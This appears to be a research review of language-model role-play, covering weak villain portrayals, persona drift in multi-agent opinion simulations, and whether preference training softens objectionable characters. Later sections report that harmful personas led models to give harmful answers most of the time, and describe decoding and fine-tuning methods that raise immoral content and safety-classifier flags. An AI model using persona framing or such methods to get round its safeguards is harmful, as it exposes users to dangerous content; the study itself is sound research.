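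This portrayal of Erawan keeps the malice but loses the subtlety, so in the terms used for persona failures it is closer to caricature than to softening. Yi and colleagues suggest that guardrails may penalise deceptive language more than open aggression, which would make their explanation fit this portrayal, but they didn't test the idea. Both characters give away secrets (she the location of a key, he his family history), which supports the idea, since a model trained to be forthcoming might do this. A model that is bad at keeping track of what a schemer would hide might do it too, but if poor planning were the whole problem, reasoning before answering should have helped.

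The trait penalties are weaker evidence than they look, because "loyal" also has a high penalty and nobody trains models to avoid portraying loyalty. Among villains, its penalty is 3.74, well above "cruel" (3.33) and above the traits that Yi and colleagues single out as hardest, such as "hypocritical" (3.55) and "deceitful" (3.54). That figure is noisy because only 23 villains are loyal, but the 110 loyal paragons have a penalty of 3.43, which is still higher than the one for cruel villains.

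A trait's penalty also seems to reflect every failure in portraying the characters who have it, not just failures to portray that trait. Since 181 of the 200 villains are cruel, the penalty for cruelty is close to the average for all villains. Penalties vary far more between characters than between traits. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both labelled malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, yet Kate's penalty is 3.70 and Lilith's is 1.89. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully of *Trainspotting*, has a penalty of only 1.29, and a model that played him as openly aggressive would still be fairly accurate.

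The argument has two larger gaps. First, Yi and colleagues never compared a model before and after safety training, so they couldn't tell whether the training lowered its scores. Second, the judge is a language model that presumably had similar training. It may be poor at recognizing how a deceitful person talks, or it may mark down a faithful portrayal because the content is unpleasant. The study includes no human ratings to check this.

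The finding that models score lower when playing egoists and villains holds up against most of these objections, since it appears in many different models and with both versions of the prompt. The cause is much less certain. The title's claim that models are too good to play villains is also uncertain, because a model that plays a schemer as a brawler portrays that character badly, but not because it is too good.

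### A second test, with human raters

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, found the same gap with different characters and some newer models. They wrote detailed profiles of 109 characters from films, television dramas and animation and 102 invented ones. GPT-4o rated each profile's morality from 1 to 10, and the researchers classed characters rated 5 or below as immoral. Three graduate students labelled 40 of the profiles, and their majority label matched GPT-4o's for 90% of them.

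Five open models played these characters in two tests, and GPT-4o judged both. In PersonaGym, a model answers single interview questions in character and gets a score from 1 to 5. In CoSER, one model plays three characters together for 18 turns, and the researchers counted a scene as immoral if at least two of the three characters were immoral. CoSER uses a different scale, but higher scores are better on both.

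| Model | Interview, moral | Interview, immoral | Scene, moral | Scene, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.64 | 4.29 | 24.88 | 18.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.80 | 4.47 | 38.06 | 29.66 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.71 | 4.39 | 35.04 | 29.15 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.72 | 4.51 | 26.81 | 20.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.68 | 4.39 | 44.82 | 35.60 |

All ten differences are statistically significant. Whether a character was famous or invented had little effect by comparison. A faithful portrayal of a villain could lower the interview score, because one of the score's five components is control of toxic language.

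Human raters, who scored a sample of the output from two of the models on a five-point scale, also gave moral characters higher scores than immoral ones, but in the interviews the gap was smaller than in GPT-4o's ratings. For Qwen3-8B's interviews, they gave moral characters 4.32 and immoral ones 4.11, a gap of 0.21, compared with GPT-4o's 0.35. For Mistral Small's interviews, the gap was 0.13, compared with GPT-4o's 0.32. In the scenes, the human gaps were 0.50 for Qwen3-8B and 0.24 for Mistral Small. These figures are rough, because only one person rated each item and the rating mixed fidelity with the quality of the dialogue, but they suggest that the gap is real and that an automated judge may exaggerate it.

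Villains might also score badly for reasons other than their morality, such as the stories they appear in. To test this, Jun and colleagues had a model rewrite each profile to the opposite morality while keeping the name, age and other personal details. Turning moral characters immoral lowered Qwen3-235B's scene score by 22.17 points, but turning immoral characters moral raised it by only 3.47. Heroes rewritten as villains scored 15.89, far below the original villains' 29.66, so the rewriting itself must have lowered scores, perhaps because a famous hero with a villain's goals is an incoherent character.

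If the damage is the same in both directions, averaging the two changes cancels it out. That leaves a morality effect of about 12.8 points for Qwen3-235B and 10.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, somewhat larger than the gaps in the table. Rewriting only the moral characters' goals lowered their scores by 12.1 and 14.7 points.

Jun and colleagues also found that scores held fairly steady as more characters had immoral personality traits, but fell steeply as more had immoral goals and principles. Models can apparently keep up a disagreeable manner more easily than they can pursue immoral goals. That would help explain why egoists, who are defined by what they want, were so hard to portray in Moral RolePlay. The gap widened after preference training in the one model they examined at several stages of training, but one model isn't enough to establish the cause.

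### One generic bad person

Two experiments with personality questionnaires further support the idea that models lack subtlety rather than malice. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to be a Machiavellian manipulator. On twelve invented situations, such as whether to take credit for a team's work, its average answer rose from 1.38 to 4.83 on a five-point scale where 5 is the darkest choice. The average was the same in all five trials. It could only be that high if the model also chose dark answers to the two questions about deception, one of which concerns hiding a car's defect from a buyer.

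In a separate game, the model saw the payoffs of two options and sent a message to a trusting partner who couldn't see them. Its messages were the same with the Machiavellian prompt as without it, so it didn't lie any more than before, even though it readily described itself as a liar. Amplifying features inside the model associated with manipulation made its answers more exploitative and aggressive, but again no more deceptive. The game had only six scenarios and the results come from one model, so the finding needs a larger test.

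The other experiment, which compared models with people, is described in Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, a newsletter article by a psychologist whose personality scale the study used. Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 404 people in China and collected 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek playing various personalities. People with darker personalities paid less attention to moral rules, and so did the models' dark characters. But those characters ignored the rules almost completely, which no real group did. The models also played Machiavellians, narcissists, psychopaths and sadists in almost the same way, even when given a description of how the four differ.

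Language models write flat characters of other kinds too, not only flat villains. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared stories by language models with stories by people and found that the models' characters were more stereotypical and more likely to reach a neat conclusion. Flatness may lower a villain's score more than a hero's in a fidelity test, because a hero with no traits beyond kindness and bravery can still match the profile, while a schemer needs a hidden purpose to match. Some of the gap between heroes and villains could therefore come from a general weakness in writing characters.

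Tests that check only whether a model softens a villain will miss this failure. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes a game villain who must not show players genuine sympathy or become their guide, however much they plead with him. Full marks require a consistently threatening, contemptuous or coldly amused tone, so the shouting Erawan might well pass.

### Better villains, at some cost in safety

Instructions alone seem to do little. When Jun and colleagues told Qwen3-8B more firmly to stay in character, its score rose by 0.8 points on immoral scenes and fell by 1.6 on moral ones.

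They had more success with a method that changes how the model picks each word and needs no further training. The model makes two predictions for every token, one from the full profile and one from a copy without the fields that a classifier marks as immoral. The method then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde z = z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $z_{\text{full}}$ and $z_{\text{clean}}$ are the scores that the two versions give each possible next token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment (the researchers used 1). The formula further raises the scores of tokens that the character's immoral goals make more likely.

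In immoral scenes, the part of the CoSER score that measures fidelity to the profile rose from 6.39 to 14.38 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 for Mistral Small. It hardly fell in moral scenes. Human raters agreed that the portrayals of immoral characters had improved, clearly for Qwen (2.69 to 3.25) but only slightly for Mistral (3.39 to 3.47). The share of immoral characters' lines flagged by a safety classifier roughly doubled, from 0.30% to 0.69% for Qwen and from 0.22% to 0.50% for Mistral. Those rates are low, but they come from models talking to each other, and a user seeking harmful content would push harder.

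Jun and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that their judge rewards fidelity, since a judge that favored nice characters would have lowered the scores. The improvement does rule out that bias, but it doesn't show that the judge can distinguish a cunning villain from a blatant one, because a method that amplifies immoral content could produce more of either.

Training on villains' dialogue can also help models portray such characters. *The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogue and raised the share spoken by villains from 0% to 50%. Scores for role knowledge, style and negative social behaviour rose steadily, while scores on tests about offensive and biased content steadily worsened. *PersonaArena* (2026), which turns simulated conversations into training data for role-play, leaves the ethics of evil roles to future work.

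Tang and colleagues tried to preserve role-playing ability by making the model's caution depend on the situation. Their model first writes two numbers, the weights to give safety and the role, and then replies accordingly. They added training examples to teach it to favour safety when a user's question comes close to the harmful things the character is known for. A model playing the Joker can then talk about chaos as the script requires, but should hold back when a user asks how to build a bomb. With those examples, the model did better on the safety tests and lost only a little of its role-playing ability.

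## Do simulated people keep their assigned views during a conversation?

Simulated people often drift from their assigned views during a conversation, and how far they drift depends heavily on the language model used. A model that can express almost any political position in a single answer may stop expressing its assigned position a few turns later, once its prompt also contains other speakers' arguments.

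Researchers study this with groups of agents, each a copy of a language model with its own persona and record of the conversation. The agents exchange messages, and the researchers repeatedly measure each one's opinion on a numerical scale.

### Climate-change deniers who changed their minds

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), Chuang, Goyal and colleagues ran groups of ten agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each persona had a name, age, occupation, political leaning and initial belief. At each of 100 steps, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. A second language model rated the reaction on a five-point scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Two agents started at each point, so the initial average opinion was 0 and the standard deviation, which the researchers call diversity, was 1.49.

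Each of the 15 topics was a question with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a government conspiracy. The agents discussed a true claim about each topic in some runs and a false one in others. Some prompts also told agents to show confirmation bias. The weak version told them to be more likely to believe information that supported their views, and the strong version told them to dismiss everything else. The table shows the agents' final opinions in runs where they kept a full record of their messages.

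| Claim | Confirmation bias | Average opinion | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Weak | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

With no confirmation bias, the groups moved toward the truth and lost more than half their initial disagreement. The strong prompt prevented most of this loss. Chuang and colleagues compare the result to the fragmentation in older mathematical models, but diversity never rose much above its starting value of 1.49. The prompt seems to have preserved the initial disagreement rather than pushing the agents further apart.

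In another test, all ten agents started out firmly believing that global warming is a hoax. By the end they mostly rejected the idea, with an average of −1.3. The result depended on how the claim was worded. When the claim was that global warming is real, and all ten agents started by strongly denying it, the average rose only from −2 to −1.2, so they were still deniers at the end. GPT-3.5 apparently rejected a false claim more readily than it accepted a true one, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to refute misinformation during training.

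In a control condition, the agents gave their opinion ten times without talking to one another. Their answers still tended to move toward the truth, so persuasion can't fully explain the shift.

### Partisans who moved toward the model's default

Because all of those topics have a correct answer, the experiment can't show whether the agents moved toward the truth or toward the model's default answer. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) used political topics instead. They had GPT-3.5 write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, and represented the model's own leaning with a third debater whose only instruction was "You are an American". The agents rated how serious the issue was, from 0 to 10, before the debate and after each round of turns. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different personas.

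The default agent hardly moved, while the partisans moved toward it, mostly in the first round. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the default agent's position was closer to the Democrats', so the Republicans moved a long way. On illegal immigration, it had no clear lean, and both sides moved toward the middle. The partisans drifted in the same direction in conversations without the default agent.

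Pairs of simulated Republicans also became more moderate when they talked to each other. Real partisans may do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England by Hobolt and colleagues, in which groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarized.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether the model's leaning caused the drift by changing that leaning. They trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers it had given to political questions while playing a Republican, then repeated the debates with the original persona prompts. All three debaters now rated climate change as less serious, and ratings of illegal immigration rose. The debaters' views shifted in the same direction as the model's default. A general tendency toward accuracy can't explain this, because the debaters moved away from the scientific view of climate change.

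### A weighted average with an anchor

A simple equation reproduces several of these patterns. Each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its present opinion, the other agents' opinions and a fixed anchor that belongs to the model:

$$x_i(t+1)=s\,x_i(t)+n\,\bar x_{-i}(t)+a\,b,\qquad s+n+a=1$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of agent $i$ in round $t$, $\bar x_{-i}(t)$ is the average opinion of the others, and $b$ is the anchor. The agent's own opinion, its neighbours' opinions and the anchor have weights $s$, $n$ and $a$.

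Suppose agents rate the seriousness of a problem from 0 to 10, the anchor is 8, and the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A Republican who starts at 2 and talks to a Democrat at 9 moves to $0.6\times2+0.2\times9+0.2\times8=4.6$ in the first round. The table shows three rounds of ratings for this pair and for a pair of Republicans who start at 2 and 3.

| | Republican | Democrat | Republican A | Republican B |
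|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 9.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Round 1 | 4.60 | 7.40 | 3.40 | 3.80 |
| Round 2 | 5.84 | 6.96 | 4.40 | 4.56 |
| Round 3 | 6.50 | 6.94 | 5.15 | 5.22 |

In the mixed pair, disagreement shrinks quickly. With two agents, each round's gap is $s-n=0.4$ times the previous one, so it falls from 7 to 2.8, 1.1 and 0.4. The pair's average moves more slowly, covering a fifth of its remaining distance to the anchor of 8 each round (5.5, 6.0, 6.4, 6.7). By the third round the agents nearly agree, but both will keep rising toward 8.

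The two Republicans end above 5, although both started at 3 or below. Without the anchor ($a = 0$), every new opinion would be an average of existing ones, so no agent could leave the range from 2 to 3. That special case is the DeGroot model, a standard model of how groups reach consensus.

A related equation, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, replaces the shared anchor with each agent's own starting opinion. With the same weights, the mixed pair would settle at different opinions, 4.3 and 6.7. This behavior is closer to what a researcher wants from a persona, which should respond to arguments without losing its original view.

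The weights in the example are illustrative. The Democrat in the table falls below 8 before rising again, but in the debates that Taubenfeld and colleagues ran, partisans approached the default agent's position without passing it. Matching those debates would require a smaller weight for the neighbours. Drift may also be less gradual than the equation implies. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses models from physics to predict a sudden shift to a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold.

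*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) tested a version of this equation in which each agent has its own anchor. The agents had no personas or political opinions. Three copies of a model diagnosed a patient from a list of symptoms, and in each of five further rounds every copy read one neighbour's answer and revised its own probabilities. The researchers repeated the experiment 30 times with each of three models and looked for opinions that left their starting range.

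With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease rose at least 0.10 above every agent's starting value in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers then estimated the anchors from some runs of a case and used them to predict another. For Llama, the anchor equation explained 44% of the variation in opinion changes, while the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models explained about 5%. For Qwen, it did no better than those two, and for gpt-oss it did much worse.

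The evidence for a hidden anchor therefore comes mainly from one model. Pokharel and Dantu also inferred the anchor from the model's answers, so they can't tell whether anything inside the model corresponds to it. If Llama has one, it isn't especially accurate, since its groups favoured the correct disease in only 43% of runs, the lowest share of the three models.

### Accuracy, default or agreement?

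Agents may also drift because they tend to agree. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), which had models debate to improve their answers to reasoning problems, describes the agents as relatively "agreeable" and suggests instruction tuning or RLHF as a possible cause. But an agent can agree with the other speakers or with the statement under discussion, and these tendencies have different effects.

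In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, a question with no factual answer about whether a ship is still the same ship after every part is gradually replaced. Each agent had an opinion on a seven-point scale. In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion, and the other agent could accept, reject or ignore the argument and change its opinion by at most one point.

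When opinions were evenly spread at the start and the statement was that the ship was the same, the agents came to agree with it. They also came to agree when the statement was that the ship was different. A fixed view about the ship can't explain both results, so these agents must have drifted toward agreeing with whichever statement they were given.

When every agent started out disagreeing with the statement, most Mistral 7B agents still ended up agreeing, while Llama 3 8B agents continued to disagree. In groups whose starting opinions were evenly spread, Mistral agents mainly accepted arguments in favour of the statement, and Llama agents accepted almost any argument. The first version of the study described the agents as sycophantic. The journal version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), argues instead that they selectively adopt the more agreeable opinions,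 which fits Mistral better than Llama.

The wording had the opposite effect in the 2023 experiment. Chuang and colleagues found an average of −1.33 for false claims and 0.52 for true ones. If the effects of truth and wording add together, these figures imply a pull of about 0.93 toward the truth and about 0.41 toward rejecting the claim, whether true or false.

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) measured several of these influences at once. Pairs of agents discussed climate change, the dangers of AI or the distribution of wealth for five rounds. The researchers measured opinions on both a statement and its negation, and recorded the model's answer when it had no assigned opinion. They then fitted an equation much like the weighted average, with an added term for the tendency to answer "agree".

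The main influence was agreement with the statement in DolphinMixtral (a version of Mixtral fine-tuned to remove alignment), the model's default view in the ordinary Mixtral 8x7B, and the other agent's opinion in GPT-4o-mini. Where the other agent had an influence, it faded quickly, falling by about 96% after the first round in DolphinMixtral.

These experiments suggest four tests for telling the kinds of drift apart. The table shows what each kind would predict on its own.

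| Test | Toward accuracy | Toward the default | Toward the statement | Toward other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the statement | Same view of the topic | Same view of the topic | Opposite view | Same view of the topic |
| Fine-tune the model to a new default | No change | New destination | No change | No change |
| Start everyone on one side | Drift if that side is wrong | Drift if the default differs | Drift if they disagree with the statement | No drift out of the starting range |
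| Remove the discussion | Drift continues | Drift continues | Drift continues | Drift stops |

A single test is rarely enough. Removing the discussion, for example, separates social influence from everything else but can't distinguish accuracy from the default.

### Recent models differ widely

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) reports two of these tests on recent commercial models. Over 20 rounds, ten agents discussed government subsidies for electric vehicles, and each agent read everyone's statements. After each round, the agents answered six survey questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from −1 (against subsidies) to 1 (for them). Three questions favoured subsidies and three opposed them, so an agent that agreed with everything would score 0.

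In one version, five agents were committed supporters, such as a climate scientist who considered subsidies a moral necessity, and five were committed opponents. In the control runs, the agents answered the survey 20 times without reading or writing any statements. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the ten final opinions, and movement is the average distance between an agent's first and last opinions.

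| Model | Spread, discussion | Spread, control | Movement, discussion | Movement, control | On assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 60% |

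GPT-4.1, the oldest of the five models, kept its two camps furthest apart, so newer models aren't necessarily better at keeping opposing views apart. Only 60% of Claude Opus 5's agents were still on their assigned side after the discussion. Half of the others had switched sides, and the rest apparently ended at the exact midpoint.

The researchers attribute the loss of assigned views to interaction, because every agent in the control runs stayed on its own side. That holds for agents changing sides, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol still moved about half as far in the control as in the discussion. Much of their drift may therefore come from answering the same survey repeatedly. Agents in the control neither read other agents' arguments nor wrote statements, so the rest of the drift could come from either activity.

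The control mattered even more for interpreting results from agents with milder personas, such as a rural mechanic with doubts about the cost of electric cars. Their spread started at 0.47. With Claude Opus 5, it fell to 0.16 after the discussion and to 0.14 with no discussion, so the drop is not evidence of persuasion. With GPT-4.1, the spread rose to 0.60 without discussion and fell to 0.34 with it.

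Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also fitted several equations to the discussions among these milder personas. The shared-anchor equation fitted best only for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an anchor at −0.29, mildly against subsidies. The Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted best for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. An equation with a pull toward the extremes fitted best for Claude Sonnet 5, and no equation was clearly best for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

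When the topic changed to a four-day working week, the best equation changed for Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5, but the models ranked similarly by final spread (rank correlation 0.83). How strongly a model's agents converge therefore seems to carry over between topics better than the best equation does, although both topics were economic and each condition had only three to five runs.

When agents could choose whom to listen to, GPT-4.1's agents mostly chose like-minded peers, which kept the spread at 0.44 instead of 0.34. Agents run on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol showed no such preference. When all agents started out neutral, no model's population split into camps.

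### How much do real people move?

In a faithful simulation, people's views should shift somewhat during a conversation, because real people influence one another. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, measured how much real people's views shift. They recruited 2,832 people in the United States, put them in groups of four to discuss one of 107 controversial topics, and kept the 697 groups (2,788 people) that validly completed every stage. Each person chatted with each of the other three in turn, and gave a private opinion on a six-point scale before and after. The researchers then created a simulated counterpart of each person from that person's demographics, initial opinion and first public post, and had the counterparts carry out the rest of the discussion.

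The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among real people and by 0.34 among counterparts simulated by Llama 3.1 8B. The counterparts also moved too readily toward their first partner's opinion. One participant distrusted mainstream news organizations throughout, but the simulated version said it had changed its mind and ended at the opposite end of the scale. After the model was trained on human discussions, the standard deviation in its groups fell by 0.06, slightly less than in the real ones. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and larger models may match people more or less closely.

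*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared five models with 526 registered voters who discussed national policy at a 2019 event called America in One Room. The voters answered survey questions before and after the event. Wali and Tayyab gave the models personas with the same demographics as the voters and asked the same questions before and after a balanced briefing. The table shows the average change, on a scale from 0 to 10, across five questions about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters think clearly. A positive change means more hostility.

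| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Three models became less hostile, as people did, but by five to seven times as much. GPT-5.1 became more hostile, and DeepSeek V3 hardly changed. Wali and Tayyab call the underlying problem "self-sycophancy", in which a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of responding to the information. GPT-5.1's result shows that simulated partisans don't always drift toward moderation. Unlike in the earlier results, the persona may have become more stereotypical.

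The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because real participants also talked in small groups and heard from competing experts, while simulated participants only read a briefing. In an exploratory version where simulated participants also saw one another's responses, GPT-5.1's increase in hostility shrank to 0.17, but Gemini's change grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

A control experiment raises a more basic doubt about how much the briefing's content caused the shifts. Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, and hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. They conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's increase in hostility. But the irrelevant articles also changed the models' answers more than three times as much as days of deliberation changed real people's. More than half of Gemini's apparent response to the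 political briefing could have come from placing any text before the question.

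## Does preference training cause the failure?

Preference training probably isn't the main reason that models misrepresent people with incongruous views. It is a more plausible reason that models soften objectionable views, though nobody has isolated its effect there. Most studies compare a base model with the finished assistant, so any difference they find could come from instruction tuning, preference training or the further reinforcement learning that now often follows.

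Three mechanisms could cause the failure. Models may learn from ordinary text which views go with which groups, and then give the group too much weight. Preference training may make some content less likely no matter who is supposed to be speaking. Or a post-trained model may play every character through its default character, the Assistant, so that traces of the Assistant's manner remain. More than one mechanism could operate at once, but they predict different failures.

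### Stereotypes learned from text

In the text that base models learn from, people described as liberal probably argue for a smaller military more often than for a larger one. A prompt about a liberal who wants a larger military therefore gives a model two conflicting pieces of evidence about what comes next. Bayes' rule shows how they would combine:

$$\frac{P(v\mid g,c)}{P(\neg v\mid g,c)}=\frac{P(v\mid g)}{P(\neg v\mid g)}\times\frac{P(c\mid v,g)}{P(c\mid \neg v,g)}$$

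Here $v$ means that the speaker voices the view, $g$ is the group label, and $c$ is the clause in the prompt that states the view. The first fraction on the right is the odds of the view within the group. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the clause indicates the view. The table uses a ratio of 12.6 throughout.

| Share of the group with the view | Odds from the group alone | Odds with the clause | How often the model voices the view |
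|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.66 | 40% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 3.15 | 76% |
| 50% | 1 | 12.6 | 93% |
| 80% | 4 | 50.4 | 98% |

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a model. A ratio of 12.6 makes the 20% row match the 75.9% that incongruous political personas scored in the 2024 experiment with seven models. The ratio also gives roughly the right pattern for the effects of group labels. If the 50% row stands for a persona with no group, a clashing label lowers the score by 17 points and a matching one raises it by only 5, compared with 15.7 and 0.9 in the experiment.

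A person reading the prompt would treat the stated view as settled, which amounts to an infinite ratio. With a ratio of 100, the model would express the 20% view 96% of the time and the 80% view almost always, so the gap would shrink to under 4 points. A model can therefore get better at portraying unusual people without losing any of its stereotypes, by giving the prompt more weight. Training a model to follow instructions should increase that weight.

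None of this requires preference training, and the gap measured in 2024 was about the same size for RLHF, DPO and SFT-only models. A base model should show the gap too, but that experiment didn't include one.

### Rewards against certain content

RLHF searches for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. Researchers measure that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. The best possible solution to this problem is

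$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a possible answer. The model gives that answer with probability $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ before preference training and $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ afterwards. The reward is $r(x,y)$, and $\beta$ sets how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. The symbol $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Real training, whether by RLHF or DPO, only approximates this solution.

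Suppose a prompt asks for a man who thinks wives should obey their husbands. Before preference training, the model answers in character 60% of the time and softens the answer 40% of the time. The reward model scores the softened answer 1 point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then multiplies the softened answer's weight by $e^{1/0.5}\approx7.39$, relative to the other answer, and the in-character answer falls to

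$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4\times7.39}\approx 0.17$$

A modest difference in reward has turned a model that usually plays the part into one that rarely does. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, however:

| Reward | $\beta$ | In-character answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Softened answer 1 point higher | 0.5 | 17% |
| Softened answer 1 point higher | 2 | 48% |
| Both answers equal | any | 60% |
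| In-character answer 1 point higher | 0.5 | 92% |

The effect of preference training on personas depends on what the judges rewarded when a request called for an unpleasant character. If the reward doesn't penalise an answer for expressing the view the user asked for, training causes no shift. If it favours answers that are faithful to the requested character, training makes the model easier to steer. That dependence would fit the 2024 experiment, in which the RLHF and DPO models learned from different judgements and differed on the hostile view of same-sex marriage.

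Penalties on content can also affect text outside the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document that purported to explain how to make anthrax, with no chat format and no Assistant turn. The model always changed the subject. The researchers suggest that post-training may add something like a content filter that applies to everything a model simulates. Because the test involved a biological weapon, it doesn't show that the same thing happens with ordinary prejudice, such as in a survey answer about marriage.

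Post-training can also make a model one-sided without penalizing any view. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They varied the share of training examples that gave each group's answer from 0% to 100%, and tried five sequences of training methods. On questions covered in training, the models leaned further toward the more common side than the training data did. On other questions, they leaned the same way but less strongly.

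Instruction tuning alone produced some of the strongest exaggeration, while sequences of training stages that ended in GRPO produced the weakest. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question. Models that reasoned before answering stayed much closer to the proportions in the data.

In follow-up tests on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO on balanced data also did little to remove a one-sided model's lean, while a second round of instruction tuning on balanced data brought it back to the middle. Some one-sided models were also hard to shift at run time. An intervention called "override", which doesn't change the model's weights, had a flip rate of 58% for models that were neutral after both training stages, but only 2% for models that favoured Republican answers after both. These experiments show that a model trained on few examples of a view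 could end up giving it even less often, even though no judge had objected to it. They measured default opinions, so they don't show how well the models would play a persona.

### An Assistant who plays the part

The third mechanism starts from the persona selection model, in which a base model has already learned to simulate many characters. Marks and colleagues describe each post-training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. If an example shows a patient, accurate reply, versions of the Assistant who would reply that way become more likely. Information in the prompt then changes how likely each version is again.

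The account leaves open what happens when a user asks the model to play a character other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that there is an actor behind the character. A faithful actor sets personal goals aside, while an unfaithful one might have Hamlet argue for higher actors' pay. If the Assistant is the actor and isn't entirely faithful, it might make a simulated bigot unusually considerate.

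They report one result that looks like such a leak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a *user's* message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability exercise and a script for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the coin result that led to the exercise 88% of the time and the one that led to the poisoning script 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability, which matches Nguyen's finding that this preference emerges in post-training. The experiment can't show whether the preference came from an Assistant persona influencing the user's words or from a general aversion to the content.

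Lu and colleagues looked for an internal representation of the Assistant in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play up to 275 roles and averaged its internal activity for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the default Assistant. Adding activity along this direction makes a model more Assistant-like, and subtracting it makes it less so.

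Steering models away from the Assistant persona made them take on roles more fully. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen normally replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it claimed to come from São Paulo. An economist is a harmless role, so a penalty on harmful content can't explain the original reply. However, developers may well train models to say truthfully that they are AIs, which could explain it. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role, which limits the method's use for improving role-play.

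For objectionable personas, pushing *toward* the Assistant is more informative. Lu and colleagues prompted models to adopt harmful personas, then asked them harmful questions. Without any push, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the questions without a persona. Pushing them toward the Assistant considerably reduced harmful answers but only slightly increased refusals. The models usually still answered, but more mildly. An eco-extremist persona that had recommended sabotage recommended boycotts instead, and a writer persona that had wanted to confine women's role in politics proposed training programmes for them.

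The researchers produced this softening by changing only how Assistant-like the model's activity was. A stronger Assistant is therefore enough to soften a character, but ordinary softened answers may not arise this way. The high rates without any push also suggest that these three models aren't tied very tightly to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues say that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to it.

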